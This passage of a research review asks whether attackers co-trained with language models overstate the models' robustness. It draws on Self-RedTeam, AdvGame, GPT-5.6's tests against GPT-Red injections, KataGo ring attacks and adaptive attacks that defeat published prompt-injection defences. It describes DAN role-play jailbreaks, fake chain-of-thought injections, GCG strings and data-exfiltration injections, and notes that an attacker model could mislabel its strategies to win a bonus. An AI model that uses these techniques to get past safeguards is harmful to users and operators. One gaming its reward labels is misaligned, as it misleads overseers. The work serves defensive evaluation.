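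Yu and colleagues report that their attackers covered more strategies than attackers from earlier co-training methods did. The attacker labels its own attacks, so it could earn a bonus by labelling an attack with a rare strategy that it did not use. Initial training on labelled examples and checks of the labels after training reduce this risk.

Attackers can also discover new strategies while narrowing. *MAGIC* (2026) describes an attacker that first learned from template attacks, then trained together with its target and combined strategies in ways the templates did not contain. This shows that co-training can extend an attacker's range, but variety also depends on how evenly the attacker uses its strategies. In two of Tava's runs, variety rose well above its original level early on, but both attackers ended up narrower than they began.

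### Coevolution or reinforcement learning

These experiments suggest that narrowing comes mainly from rewarding success. Attackers narrowed against frozen targets in experiments by Tava, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, and by Tan and colleagues, and in the fixed-target version of Self-RedTeam. Tava also cites research in which training language models on human feedback, with no opponent, reduced the variety of their outputs.

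Attackers generally narrowed less when the target adapted. Hillis saw something similar with sorting networks, which got stuck on a few designs when the tests were fixed and escaped when the tests evolved. In his case, though, the solutions lost variety, whereas here the tests (the attacks) do.

It is less clear how much a changing target helps. In Tava's experiment the benefit had almost disappeared after 24 updates, while Self-RedTeam kept its advantage to the end of training. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results. Tava's target learned little between attacker updates, and the attacker practised on the same 96 goals throughout. Self-RedTeam used 26,000 starting prompts, and its attacker and target were the same model. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

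The evidence partly supports premise 3, since it shows that co-trained attackers can lose variety, as coevolving tests can. It does not show that coevolution causes the loss. The target trains on a narrow set of attacks whatever the cause, but the cause affects a developer's choice of remedy. Freezing the target would probably make the attacker narrow faster, while using several targets or rewarding variety may help. A fresh attacker trained only for success against a frozen target is also likely to narrow, so it may miss weaknesses too.

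Whether a narrow attacker produces an overspecialised target is a separate question. Yu and colleagues believe it does, and that ordinary co-training therefore understates how unsafe the target is. Bullwinkel and colleagues stopped training their target once the attacker's reward levelled off, in case the target overfitted to the attacker's few strategies. They also suggest that narrow training attacks may explain the target's weaker results on one set of unfamiliar attacks. Testing that explanation would require training a second target in the same way against a more varied attacker.

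## How co-trained language models score on attacks they did not train on

Developers can test a finished target on attacks from other sources to see whether training against one attacker has left it weak elsewhere. Three research teams did this with the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and OpenAI did it with GPT-5.6. In almost every test, training also reduced the success of unfamiliar attacks, which we would not expect if targets usually overspecialised. But the size of the reduction varied widely between kinds of attack. For most of these tests, we can't tell whether the training partner's success rate was misleading, because the teams seldom report that rate for the finished target.

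### How Self-RedTeam and AdvGame train a target

In Self-RedTeam, the self-play method from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, one model plays both attacker and target. As attacker, it rewrites a request to make a harmful one harder to recognise or a harmless one look suspicious. It then replies to the rewritten request as the target. A classifier checks whether the rewritten request and the reply are harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The target is rewarded for harmless replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker is rewarded for the opposite outcomes and gets a bonus if the rewrite keeps the original intent.

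The method comes with a theorem that a target at a Nash equilibrium is safe against every prompt, including unfamiliar attacks, as judged by the model that assigns the scores. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The theorem assumes that a refusal always scores zero and a harmful reply scores less than zero. The target can always refuse, so its equilibrium score is at least zero. If some prompt still drew a harmful reply, the attacker could gain by switching to that prompt, so the two sides would not be in equilibrium. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, and the trained 7B model still failed on many held-out attacks.

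AdvGame, from Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, uses two separate models and updates both at every step:

1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and writes two new versions of it.
2. The target writes two replies to each version.
3. A judge picks the better reply in each pair. For a harmful request, this is the one that better steers the user towards safe information. For a harmless request, it is the more helpful one.
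4. The judge also picks the better attack. For a harmful request, this is the version that drew more compliance, and for a harmless one, the version that drew more evasion. A version that changes the meaning of the request cannot win.
5. Training makes the preferred attack and the preferred replies more likely.

The two sides' rewards are not exact opposites. If they were, the attacker could win by making the target produce gibberish, which is neither safe nor helpful. AdvGRPO differs by training its two models in turn and grading each reply separately.

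### Results on one 7-billion-parameter model

All three teams tested their targets on four published collections of prompts. HarmBench's adversarial prompts come from running known attack methods against various open models. The DAN ("Do Anything Now") collection contains older jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. Users shared these online, and many tell the model to play a character without restrictions. WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak contain further disguised requests. Of the four, WildJailbreak is the least independent of the training data, because Self-RedTeam and AdvGame took their training requests from its plainly worded part.

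The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after training.

| Method | Measured by | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Its developers | 27.8 to 16.1 | 30.3 to 17.9 | 86.4 to 48.9 | 39.0 to 22.2 |
| Self-RedTeam | Paulus and colleagues | 31.6 to 16.8 | 38.6 to 22.0 | 69.6 to 41.1 | 36.3 to 36.3 |
| AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | 31.6 to 4.7 | 38.6 to 1.2 | 69.6 to 8.5 | 36.3 to 10.3 |
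| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 18.8 to 8.1 | 23.7 to 2.0 | 85.9 to 31.7 | 39.3 to 25.7 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 18.8 to 4.7 | 23.7 to 1.7 | 85.9 to 21.2 | 39.3 to 24.0 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues' table gives attack success rates on HarmBench of 18.8% for the base model, 16.8% for Self-RedTeam, 4.7% for AdvGame and 4.7% for AdvGRPO with the 14B attacker. On DAN, the rates are 39.3%, 36.6%, 10.3% and 24.0%, in the same order. The table understates Self-RedTeam's effect on HarmBench because its Self-RedTeam and AdvGame figures come from Paulus and colleagues, who measured 31.6% for the base model. Against that baseline, Self-RedTeam nearly halved the success rate. The two teams used different judges, and perhaps different selections of prompts, so each team's changes from its own baseline are more reliable than comparisons between teams.

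Self-RedTeam's developers found a large improvement on DAN, but Paulus and colleagues found none when they tested a model the developers had supplied. The difference probably comes from how each team ran and judged the test, although they may not have tested exactly the same version.

Training transferred to unfamiliar attacks in every row, but unevenly. AdvGRPO with the 14B attacker cut the attack success rate by 93% on WildGuardTest and 75% on HarmBench, but by only 39% on DAN. AdvGame cut it by 97%, 85% and 72% on the same benchmarks, respectively.

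### Why the DAN attacks kept working

Bullwinkel and colleagues think their attacker's narrow framings may have left the target weak on DAN. Their results with two sizes of attacker fit this explanation. Replacing the 7B attacker with the 14B one lowered the attack success rate by 3.4 points on HarmBench and 10.5 on WildJailbreak, but by only 1.7 on DAN. We would expect this if the larger attacker made better use of the same framings without adding new ones. The evidence is weak, however, because each figure comes from a single run. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated a shorter version of the training three times, the standard deviation on DAN was 5.8 points.

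AdvGame shows a sharper contrast on another model, Llama-3.1-8B. Attack success fell from 25.0% to 7.4% on HarmBench and from 29.7% to 2.1% on WildGuardTest, but only from 49.3% to 42.0% on DAN. Paulus and colleagues also tested three other defences, built on the closely related Llama-3-8B. DAN attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time against each, although these defences also refused more harmless requests. AdvGame's target evidently could have learned to resist DAN attacks, but its training did little to encourage this.

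None of the success rates in the table went up, so these targets had not visibly overspecialised. The closest case to overspecialisation is a variant of AdvGame that Paulus and colleagues tried and found inferior. It used GRPO, as AdvGRPO does, with training text generated by an average of recent versions of each model. Attack success fell from 69.6% to 55.6% on WildJailbreak, the collection closest to the training data, but rose from 36.3% to 63.7% on DAN and slightly, from 31.6% to 33.6%, on HarmBench.

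A co-trained target model has become better at resisting attacks like those it practised on and much worse at resisting others. But this was a single run, and the training method was unstable in Paulus and colleagues' experiments, so the training may simply have damaged the model's defences in general.

### Adapting attackers compared with fixed ones

If adapting attackers cause targets to overspecialise, then targets trained on fixed attacks should do better against unfamiliar ones. The experiments found the opposite.

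Paulus and colleagues trained one target against an attacker that learned to format its output correctly but not to break the target. In another run, they changed which versions of the models wrote the training text. AdvGame normally uses an average of each model's recent versions for this, and the variant used only the newest version. The table gives attack success rates for the Qwen target:

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
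|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not learn to break the target | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Newest versions write the training text | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| No training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |

The adapting attacker made almost no difference on HarmBench, so most of the improvement there did not depend on coevolution. The adapting attacker helped on the other two collections, but less than the averaging did.

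Paulus and colleagues suggest that without averaging, the models may overfit to each other's most recent changes. Averaging blends old versions of a model, while a hall of fame stores them, but both keep each side from adapting only to its opponent's latest version. Averaging may also help by making training steadier.

Self-RedTeam's developers made a similar comparison with a 14B model. One version of the target trained on a fixed set of attacks and soon resisted nearly all of them. The other trained by self-play and had a lower rate of correct refusals during training. On unfamiliar attacks, the self-play target did better:

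| Training of the 14B target | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 74.2% | 21.7% |
| Fixed attacks | 8.3% | 51.4% | 12.2% |
| Self-play | 4.6% | 27.2% | 4.0% |

So the target with the near-perfect training score was the less robust of the two. As in Pagie and Mitchell's experiment with automata, tests that did not evolve gave the more misleading score.

Self-play also used about 50% more training examples, which may explain part of its advantage. When both versions also trained on ordinary conversations, the advantage shrank on HarmBench and WildJailbreak and disappeared on DAN, where the rates were 10.4% for fixed attacks and 10.6% for self-play.

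Wallace and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller experiment at OpenAI. They trained some targets against fixed attackers and others against attackers that learned through self-play, then tested the targets on held-out prompt injections. Self-play produced the most robust targets, even though some of the fixed attackers could try out draft attacks on the target and improve them.

These comparisons are evidence against a strong reading of premise 1, that coevolving tests usually make solutions less general. They don't show that the training partner's success rate is an accurate measure of the target's robustness, because a co-trained target can be more robust than one trained on fixed attacks and still be less robust than it appears from that rate.

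### A robustness gap for AdvGame

Bullwinkel and colleagues plot the attacker's reward during training but do not report its success rate against the finished target, and the Self-RedTeam paper also shows only training curves. We therefore cannot calculate a robustness gap from their results on fixed attacks.

Paulus and colleagues had AdvGame's final attacker write ten prompts for each goal in HarmBench's test set and counted a goal as reached if any of the ten worked. Against the finished Qwen target, the attacker reached 11.3% of the goals.

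HarmBench's fixed adversarial prompts succeeded 4.7% of the time, while the attacker reached 11.3% of its goals, which suggests a gap of −6.6 points. But the attacker had ten attempts per goal, and each fixed prompt was tried only once. The attacker's success rate per attempt could be anywhere from 1.1% to 11.3%, depending on how many of the ten attempts worked for each goal it reached. Correcting for the number of attempts could make the gap positive. The two tests also used different judges.

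Three other attack methods are a better comparison because they also search for a prompt that works on each goal. PAIR and TAP use a language model to revise prompts based on the target's replies. GCG uses the target's internal calculations to find a string of characters, often unreadable, that makes it comply. The next table compares them with AdvGame's attacker on the Qwen model.

| Attack | Base model | Finished target | Reduction | Gap (points) |
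|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame's own attacker | 55.6% | 11.3% | 80% | |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 84% | −4.1 |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% | 80% | −1.3 |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 59% | +14.0 |

On Qwen, the training partner's success rate reflects robustness to PAIR and TAP fairly well but greatly overstates robustness to GCG. The results on Llama are similar, with gaps (the method's success rate minus the partner's) of −0.6 points for PAIR, +3.1 for TAP and +14.7 for GCG. Averaged equally over the three methods, the gap is +2.9 points for Qwen and +5.7 for Llama. These figures are rough because the methods made different numbers of attempts and HarmBench has only a few hundred test goals.

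AdvGame's attacker writes ordinary language and never produces strings like GCG's, so its success rate doesn't show how often such strings would work. Paulus and colleagues deliberately excluded these attacks, reasoning that a filter for unnatural text can catch them. A developer who relies on such a filter could reasonably leave GCG out of the reference set, and the gap would then be close to zero.

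Paulus and colleagues also ran the same attacker against targets from separate runs with a slightly different training objective. It reached 8.8% of the goals on Qwen and 9.8% on Llama, compared with 11.3% and 9.7% against its own training partners. If the partners had learned to recognise this attacker's style, it should have done worse against them than against targets it had not trained with, but it did not. However, attackers from similar training runs may develop similar styles, so the other targets may have trained on much the same attacks.

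### GPT-5.6 on held-out attacks

OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-5.6 involves a far larger model and a different kind of attack, prompt injection. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to write injections for GPT-5.6's training. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, so it had never adapted its weights to GPT-5.6. The target therefore adapted last, and an attacker's success rate is most likely to overstate robustness in that order.

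Over several generations, though, OpenAI's process resembles coevolution. Wallace and colleagues have used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train each new model since GPT-5.2, and have then trained GPT-Red against those models.

Wallace and colleagues kept three kinds of material out of GPT-5.6's training:

- Stronger attacks: they measured how often GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against a target model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.
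- Unfamiliar tasks: they held out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search or the use of software tools.
- An unfamiliar area: they held out all tasks in agentic coding, in which the model edits files and runs commands to complete a software project.

GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. Some of the apparent failures may be errors in the labels or grading, which Wallace and colleagues note can keep any model from a perfect score.

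Wallace and colleagues also ran two tests based on a public competition from late 2025, in which people tried to plant instructions that would mislead AI agents. In one, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in a copy of the competition and succeeded less than 4% of the time, even though it could revise its drafts as it had in training. In the other, they replayed attacks that people had written for the competition. None worked, as the one apparent success turned out to be a grading error.

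Whether the attacker had adapted to the finished model differs from test to test:

| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Adapted to the finished GPT-5.6? | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, unfamiliar tasks and coding | GPT-Red | Apparently not, since they had succeeded earlier | 11% to just under 50% |
| Copy of the competition | GPT-Red | Partly, by revising drafts | Under 4% |
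| Replayed competition attacks | People | No | None |

The stored attacks did better than an attacker that could respond to the target, but Wallace and colleagues had selected many of them for their strength, and the tasks were different. The stored attacks probably exaggerate how often GPT-Red's typical attacks would succeed, just as hard examples selected in active learning exaggerate a model's typical error rate. We therefore can't treat the difference between nearly 50% and 4% as a robustness gap.

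Good results on the held-out stronger attacks show that GPT-5.6 did not just memorise the weaker ones, and good results on the held-out coding tasks show that its resistance carries over to new tasks. But if GPT-Red wrote all the attacks, GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognise features that they share but that attacks from another source would lack.

The replayed attacks come from other sources and use the same scenarios as GPT-Red's live exercise. Treating them as the reference set gives a robustness gap between −4 points and zero, so GPT-Red's success rate did not overstate robustness compared with these attacks. However, people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed. Replaying them can show whether a model still has old weaknesses, but not whether it has new ones or what the same people would try next.

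The human attacks were also a weaker test from the start. IT Brief UK reported that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%.

None of these tests used an attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6. The live exercise is more demanding than a replay because GPT-Red can revise its drafts, but GPT-Red still starts with strategies it learned against earlier models. If those strategies no longer work, it may run out of attempts before it finds one that does.

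### Later figures for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, of which Sol is the most capable, Terra is cheaper and Luna is the fastest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported new figures from a 3 August 2026 update to the system card, the document in which OpenAI describes a model's safety tests. Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. Indirect attacks, hidden in material such as emails and web pages, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

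Indirect attacks thus succeeded about 75 times as often against Sol as GPT-Red's direct ones. Results in the original June system card also varied among indirect attacks. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Sol scored a perfect 1.000 for resisting injections through connectors, which link the model to services such as email, but 0.910 when using other software tools. The June and August tests may have used different attacks or slightly different versions of the model, so these figures do not show a trend. Sol's failure rate appears to be zero, one in 2,000 or one in 11, depending on which figure is cited.

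Some of the largest improvements were against attacks that OpenAI's own attackers had specialised in. A "fake chain-of-thought" attack imitates the private reasoning that a model writes before it answers, so that the model mistakes the attacker's instructions for its own thoughts. Wallace and colleagues tested models on a set of these attacks, produced by an attacker that had specialised in them. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. This is a real improvement against a powerful attack, but we would expect training on GPT-Red's attacks to help most here, because GPT-Red uses fake reasoning too.

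### Whose attacks produce the published figures

Premise 4, that the robustness figure people rely on comes from the co-trained attacker, is mostly untrue of the three research methods. Their developers judge the targets mainly on public collections of attacks. Paulus and colleagues publish their attacker's success rate against the finished target, but mainly to show how strong the attacker is.

The training partner's score can still matter during development. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, used the attacker's reward to decide when to stop training. If an attacker has narrowed its range of attacks, its reward may level off while the target still has weaknesses the attacker no longer tests for. Later benchmark tests can reveal those weaknesses, but by then the reward has already affected which target the developer keeps.

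Premise 4 is closer to the truth for GPT-5.6. The 0.05% figure, reported by TechRepublic and given as 99.95% resistance by IT Brief UK, comes from GPT-Red, whose attacks OpenAI had used in GPT-5.6's training. OpenAI also publishes less favourable results on held-out attacks, as well as results on human attacks, so readers have other evidence. But the coevolution argument applies most directly to the 0.05% figure, which is the most impressive result.

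Fixed collections of attacks can also make a target look more robust than it is, so relying on them instead would not solve the problem. Self-RedTeam's developers report that it reduced the success rate of HarmBench's fixed attacks on the 7B model from 27.8% to 16.1%. They also tested X-Teaming, in which language models plan an attack over several turns of conversation and adjust it to the target's replies, and its success rate fell only from 88% to 80%.

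## What attackers trained after the defence find

The most direct test of the coevolution argument is to harden a system against one attacker, freeze it, and then let a new attacker adapt to it. Researchers have done this with image classifiers, Go programs and language models. In nearly every case, the new attacker succeeded far more often than the attacks used in training or in the original evaluation.

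Finding more failures does not by itself show overspecialisation, because a stronger search can do that with any target. The fresh attacker would also have to do better against the hardened target than an equally capable attacker would have done against the same target without the hardening. Few of the experiments were designed to make that comparison, but several include the figures needed for a rough version.

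### Image classifiers trained against a one-step attack

The clearest case of overspecialisation comes from adversarial training, in which an image classifier learns from pictures with small changes meant to make it name the wrong object.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) compared two ways of computing these changes. The one-step attack works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the classifier's error, then changes each value by a large fixed amount in that direction. The multi-step attack takes many small steps and recalculates the directions after each. It is stronger, but training with it takes several times as much computation.

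Wong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They then tested the finished networks with a multi-step attack of 50 steps from each of ten starting points:

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under the multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|
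| One step from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, but with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step from a random point near the picture | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The network in the first row was reasonably robust for part of its training, then lost all its robustness within a few passes through the data. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes one such run, in which accuracy under the one-step attack suddenly rose around the 13th pass while accuracy under a multi-step attack suddenly fell. The rise appeared on test pictures as well as training pictures, so holding out pictures would not have revealed the problem, which showed only under a different attack.

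The classifier's score under its training attack rose just as its robustness to the multi-step attack disappeared. This is overspecialisation, and it is what premise 2 predicts. The multi-step attack was equally strong before and after the collapse, so a stronger fresh attacker can't be the cause.

### How a classifier can mislead the search

The classifier can resist the one-step attack and still make the errors that the attack is meant to find. The attack relies on the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error rises fastest from the original picture. According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), training can change the network until its gradient no longer helps find harmful changes, a problem called gradient masking.

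An invented example shows how it works. Let x be the size of a change, from 0 for none to 1 for the largest allowed, and suppose that the classifier's error is

4x(1 − x).

At x = 0 the error is rising, so the one-step attack makes the full change and reaches x = 1, where the error is zero again. A multi-step attack that moves a quarter of the way at a time reaches x = 0.25, where the error is still rising, and continues to x = 0.5. The error is highest there and the slope is zero, so the attack stops. The classifier therefore passes the one-step test but fails on a smaller change.

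Wong and colleagues found evidence of this pattern. The multi-step attack tended to settle on changes between zero and the maximum on a collapsed network, whereas most of its changes were close to the maximum on a network that had not collapsed. Starting from the original picture, the one-step attack can only leave a pixel value alone or move it by the full amount. Wong and colleagues suggest that, because of this lack of variety, the network learned to be robust at those values but not between them.

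Starting each attack from a random point makes the attacks more varied, and in Wong and colleagues' experiment this was enough to prevent the collapse. But when the attack took a larger step, accuracy fell to 0.00% even from a random start. Longer training can also bring the collapse back. In *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021), a classifier trained from random starts collapsed after about 70 passes through the data. The paper's method, which learns where to start each attack, avoided the collapse. It reached 52.81% accuracy on attacked test pictures in about a third of the time that multi-step training took to reach 53.33%.

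A weak training attack therefore does not necessarily produce a weak defence. Wong and colleagues checked this on small networks that read handwritten digits by calculating the exact share of test pictures on which no permitted change would cause an error. The share was 96.8% for a network trained with the random-start attack. The estimate from the multi-step attack was 97.53%, less than one percentage point too high.

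The collapse shows that overspecialisation can happen even when the training program recomputes every attack against the current target. But the one-step attack is a much simpler attacker than a language model. It always searches the same way and can't switch to smaller steps when large ones stop working. An attacker that learns could in principle make that switch, provided it still tries smaller steps occasionally.

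### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

Go programs have faced attackers that do learn. KataGo, the strongest open-source program in these experiments, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo in 97% of games. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, then captured all of it.

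Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried to remove this weakness in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* They put KataGo through nine rounds of training, each with two stages:

1. The program played 18% of its games against the latest attacker, which was frozen, and the rest against itself. Training stopped once its win rate against the attacker levelled off.
2. The program was then frozen while the attacker trained against it. Training stopped once the attacker won most games at a chosen search level, or when it reached a limit on computation.

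The program quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each new attacker when using 256 visits. Visits measure how much the program searches before a move, and more visits make it stronger. The final program also beat all the earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games from every round. The data served as an archive, much like a hall of fame.

Tseng and colleagues then tested the final program against three attackers it had not trained against. The first was the ninth in the sequence, which trained after the program's last update. The other two had never trained against the intermediate versions of the program. One started from an early version of the original attacker, and the other from the finished original.

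| Attacker | Visits used by the hardened program | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the sequence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth in the sequence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| New, from the early version | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New, from the early version | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| New, from the finished original | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| New, from the finished original | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

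The shares in the last column make the attacks' compute look smaller relative to the hardening than it was, because they also count all of KataGo's original training. By Tseng and colleagues' figures, the hardening alone took about 6,600 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), nearly all of it to train attackers. The new attacker that needed the least compute took 1,401 GPU-days, about a fifth as much.

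In the last round of training, the program used 300 visits and lost about 3% of its games against its training partner. At 512 visits, it lost 81% and 91% of its games against the two new attackers, which gives robustness gaps of about 78 and 88 percentage points. The extra visits should have helped the program, so the gaps would probably be even larger at equal visits.

However, the training partner in that round was weak from the start. It had trained for only 308 GPU-days, against a program using at most 16 visits. At 16 visits or more, it did poorly even against the version of the program it had trained to beat. Much of the gap would therefore have existed before the program adapted to this training partner.

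### Weaknesses older than the defence

The ninth attacker beat every earlier version of the program in the sequence, even at 4,096 visits. If hardening had created the weakness it exploited, it should have failed against those earlier versions, so the weakness had probably been there all along. The nine rounds of hardening stopped some variants of the ring attack but not others, although a human player who can stop one variant can stop them all because they differ so little.

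KataGo's own developer had a similar experience. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games began from positions based on the original attack. By December 2023, KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained two new attackers against it:

- One used another version of the ring attack and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits.
- The other got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

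The developer added positions from both attackers to the training data, and by May 2024 the attackers' win rates had dropped to 3% and 0%. But a different ring attacker then won 75% of games against the May program at 4,096 visits. It had needed 293 GPU-days of further training, less than 1% of the compute used to train the program.

Earlier KataGo networks appear to have these weaknesses too. The last of these attackers also beat those networks. At 65,536 visits, it won 35% of games against the December program, while the ring attacker trained against that program won 27%. The developer found that older networks also misjudged positions from the attack that wins the two stones.

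Another experiment by Tseng and colleagues works as a control, although they ran it to test whether KataGo's design caused the weakness. They trained a new Go program that uses a transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, and never trained it against an attacker. The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against this program when it used 512 visits. After further training against the new program, the attacker won 78% of games, even though the program now used 65,536 visits.

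A gap of 75 points can therefore appear in a program that has had no hardening, because attackers fit the particular target they train against. Wallace and colleagues also found this kind of fitting with language-model attackers. When an old attacker fails and a retrained one succeeds, attacker specialisation alone may explain the difference.

The evidence is mixed on whether hardening increased the compute needed to beat the program. The new attacker that started from the early version won over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days. The original attacker took longer to reach that level against the original KataGo, which might suggest that hardening made the program easier to beat. But the original attacker eventually won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, while the new one levelled off at 4%. Each comparison rests on a single run, and progress is erratic. The original attacker improved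 little for several hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked.

One result does look like mild overspecialisation. The hardened program had become better against ring attacks, but the original KataGo beat it in 66% of ordinary games with 4,096 visits each, where equal programs would each win half. A robustness figure based only on ring attacks would not reflect this loss of strength. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of general strength in return for robustness, and other changes to the training settings may have contributed.

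*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a hybrid of KataGo's type of network and a transformer against the original ring attacker. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust than a similar conventional network, but still vulnerable. The attacker was trained against KataGo, not the hybrid, so the result can't show how the hybrid would fare against an attacker trained against it.

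### Language-model defences trained on attacks

In the broadest test on language models, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences with methods that adapt to each one. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero.

Three of the twelve defences train the model on examples of attacks. A standard set of prompt injections reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. The adaptive attacks also succeeded in every test against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and StruQ, another defence against prompt injection.

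Defences that don't change the model did about as badly. Against two that only add instructions or markers to the prompt, standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Four others were filters, which try to detect attacks before they do harm. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. These defences don't train the model, so they can't make it overspecialise. High attack success rates alone are therefore not evidence that training on attacks caused a defence's weakness.

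Nasr and colleagues also tested undefended models, which allows a better comparison. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3 70B, so the first two rows of this table show the same model with and without training on attacks:

| Model | Standard attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median tries before a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, no defence | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
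| Llama-3.3 70B with Spotlighting, a prompt defence | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Llama-3.3 70B with PIGuard, a filter | 1% | 61% | 45 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Undefended Llama already has a gap of 65 points between the two attacks. Training on attacks widened the gap to 91 points, even though the model improved against both. The standard attack became much less successful, while the adaptive attack became slightly less successful and needed more than twice as many tries. This uneven improvement makes the 5% figure misleading even without overspecialisation. However, the adaptive attack's success rate against undefended Llama was already at its maximum, so this test could not have shown training making the model more vulnerable to that attack.

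Unequal numbers of attempts also inflate the gaps. The standard attack was one fixed template, while the adaptive attack could make up to 800 tries in each scenario. Even with that many tries, the automated attack succeeded in only 69% of the 29 scenarios that people also attempted, while at least one person succeeded in every one.

The three trained defences are only a partial test of co-training, because their attacks did not keep adapting to the model throughout training as a co-trained attacker does. Nasr and colleagues compare these defences to image classifiers trained on precomputed attacks, which also fail against adaptive ones. They note that adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when the attacks are optimised inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack used there. On that view, the defences' failures are an argument for co-training.

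Data Sentinel, another of the twelve, is closer to co-training. It uses a language model to detect prompt injections, and its developers trained it against injections designed to evade it. They reported that it missed almost none, even when attackers adapted. Nasr and colleagues trained a new attacker against the finished detector and evaded it every time. The attacker could then make the protected model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it could with no defence. The training gave little protection against this attacker, but there is no sign that it made the system easier to attack than an undefended one.

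This result also depended on how long the attacker trained. Its early attempts all scored poorly, and its scores rose sharply only after a few partly worked. If Nasr and colleagues had stopped sooner, Data Sentinel would have looked robust.

### Gemini before and after training on attacks

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful comparison for a commercial model, because it used the same adaptive attack methods before and after hardening. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on prompt injections that its automated attackers had produced. The injections were designed to make the model send a user's private information to an attacker.

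Shi and colleagues first replayed attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, using tools absent from Gemini 2.5's training on attacks. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers then ran three attack methods afresh against each model, using an email tool that had appeared in that training and a calendar tool that had not. Two of the methods, TAP and Actor-Critic, write ordinary language, while the third, Beam Search, adds random-looking text.

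| Tool and attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%, so Gemini 2.5 was more robust than its predecessor to attackers that had adapted to it, but less robust than the 18% suggested. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness. The difference between 18% and 42% is only a rough measure of that overestimate, because the replayed attacks covered more tools and kinds of private information, and each adaptive figure is for the best attack that a method found.

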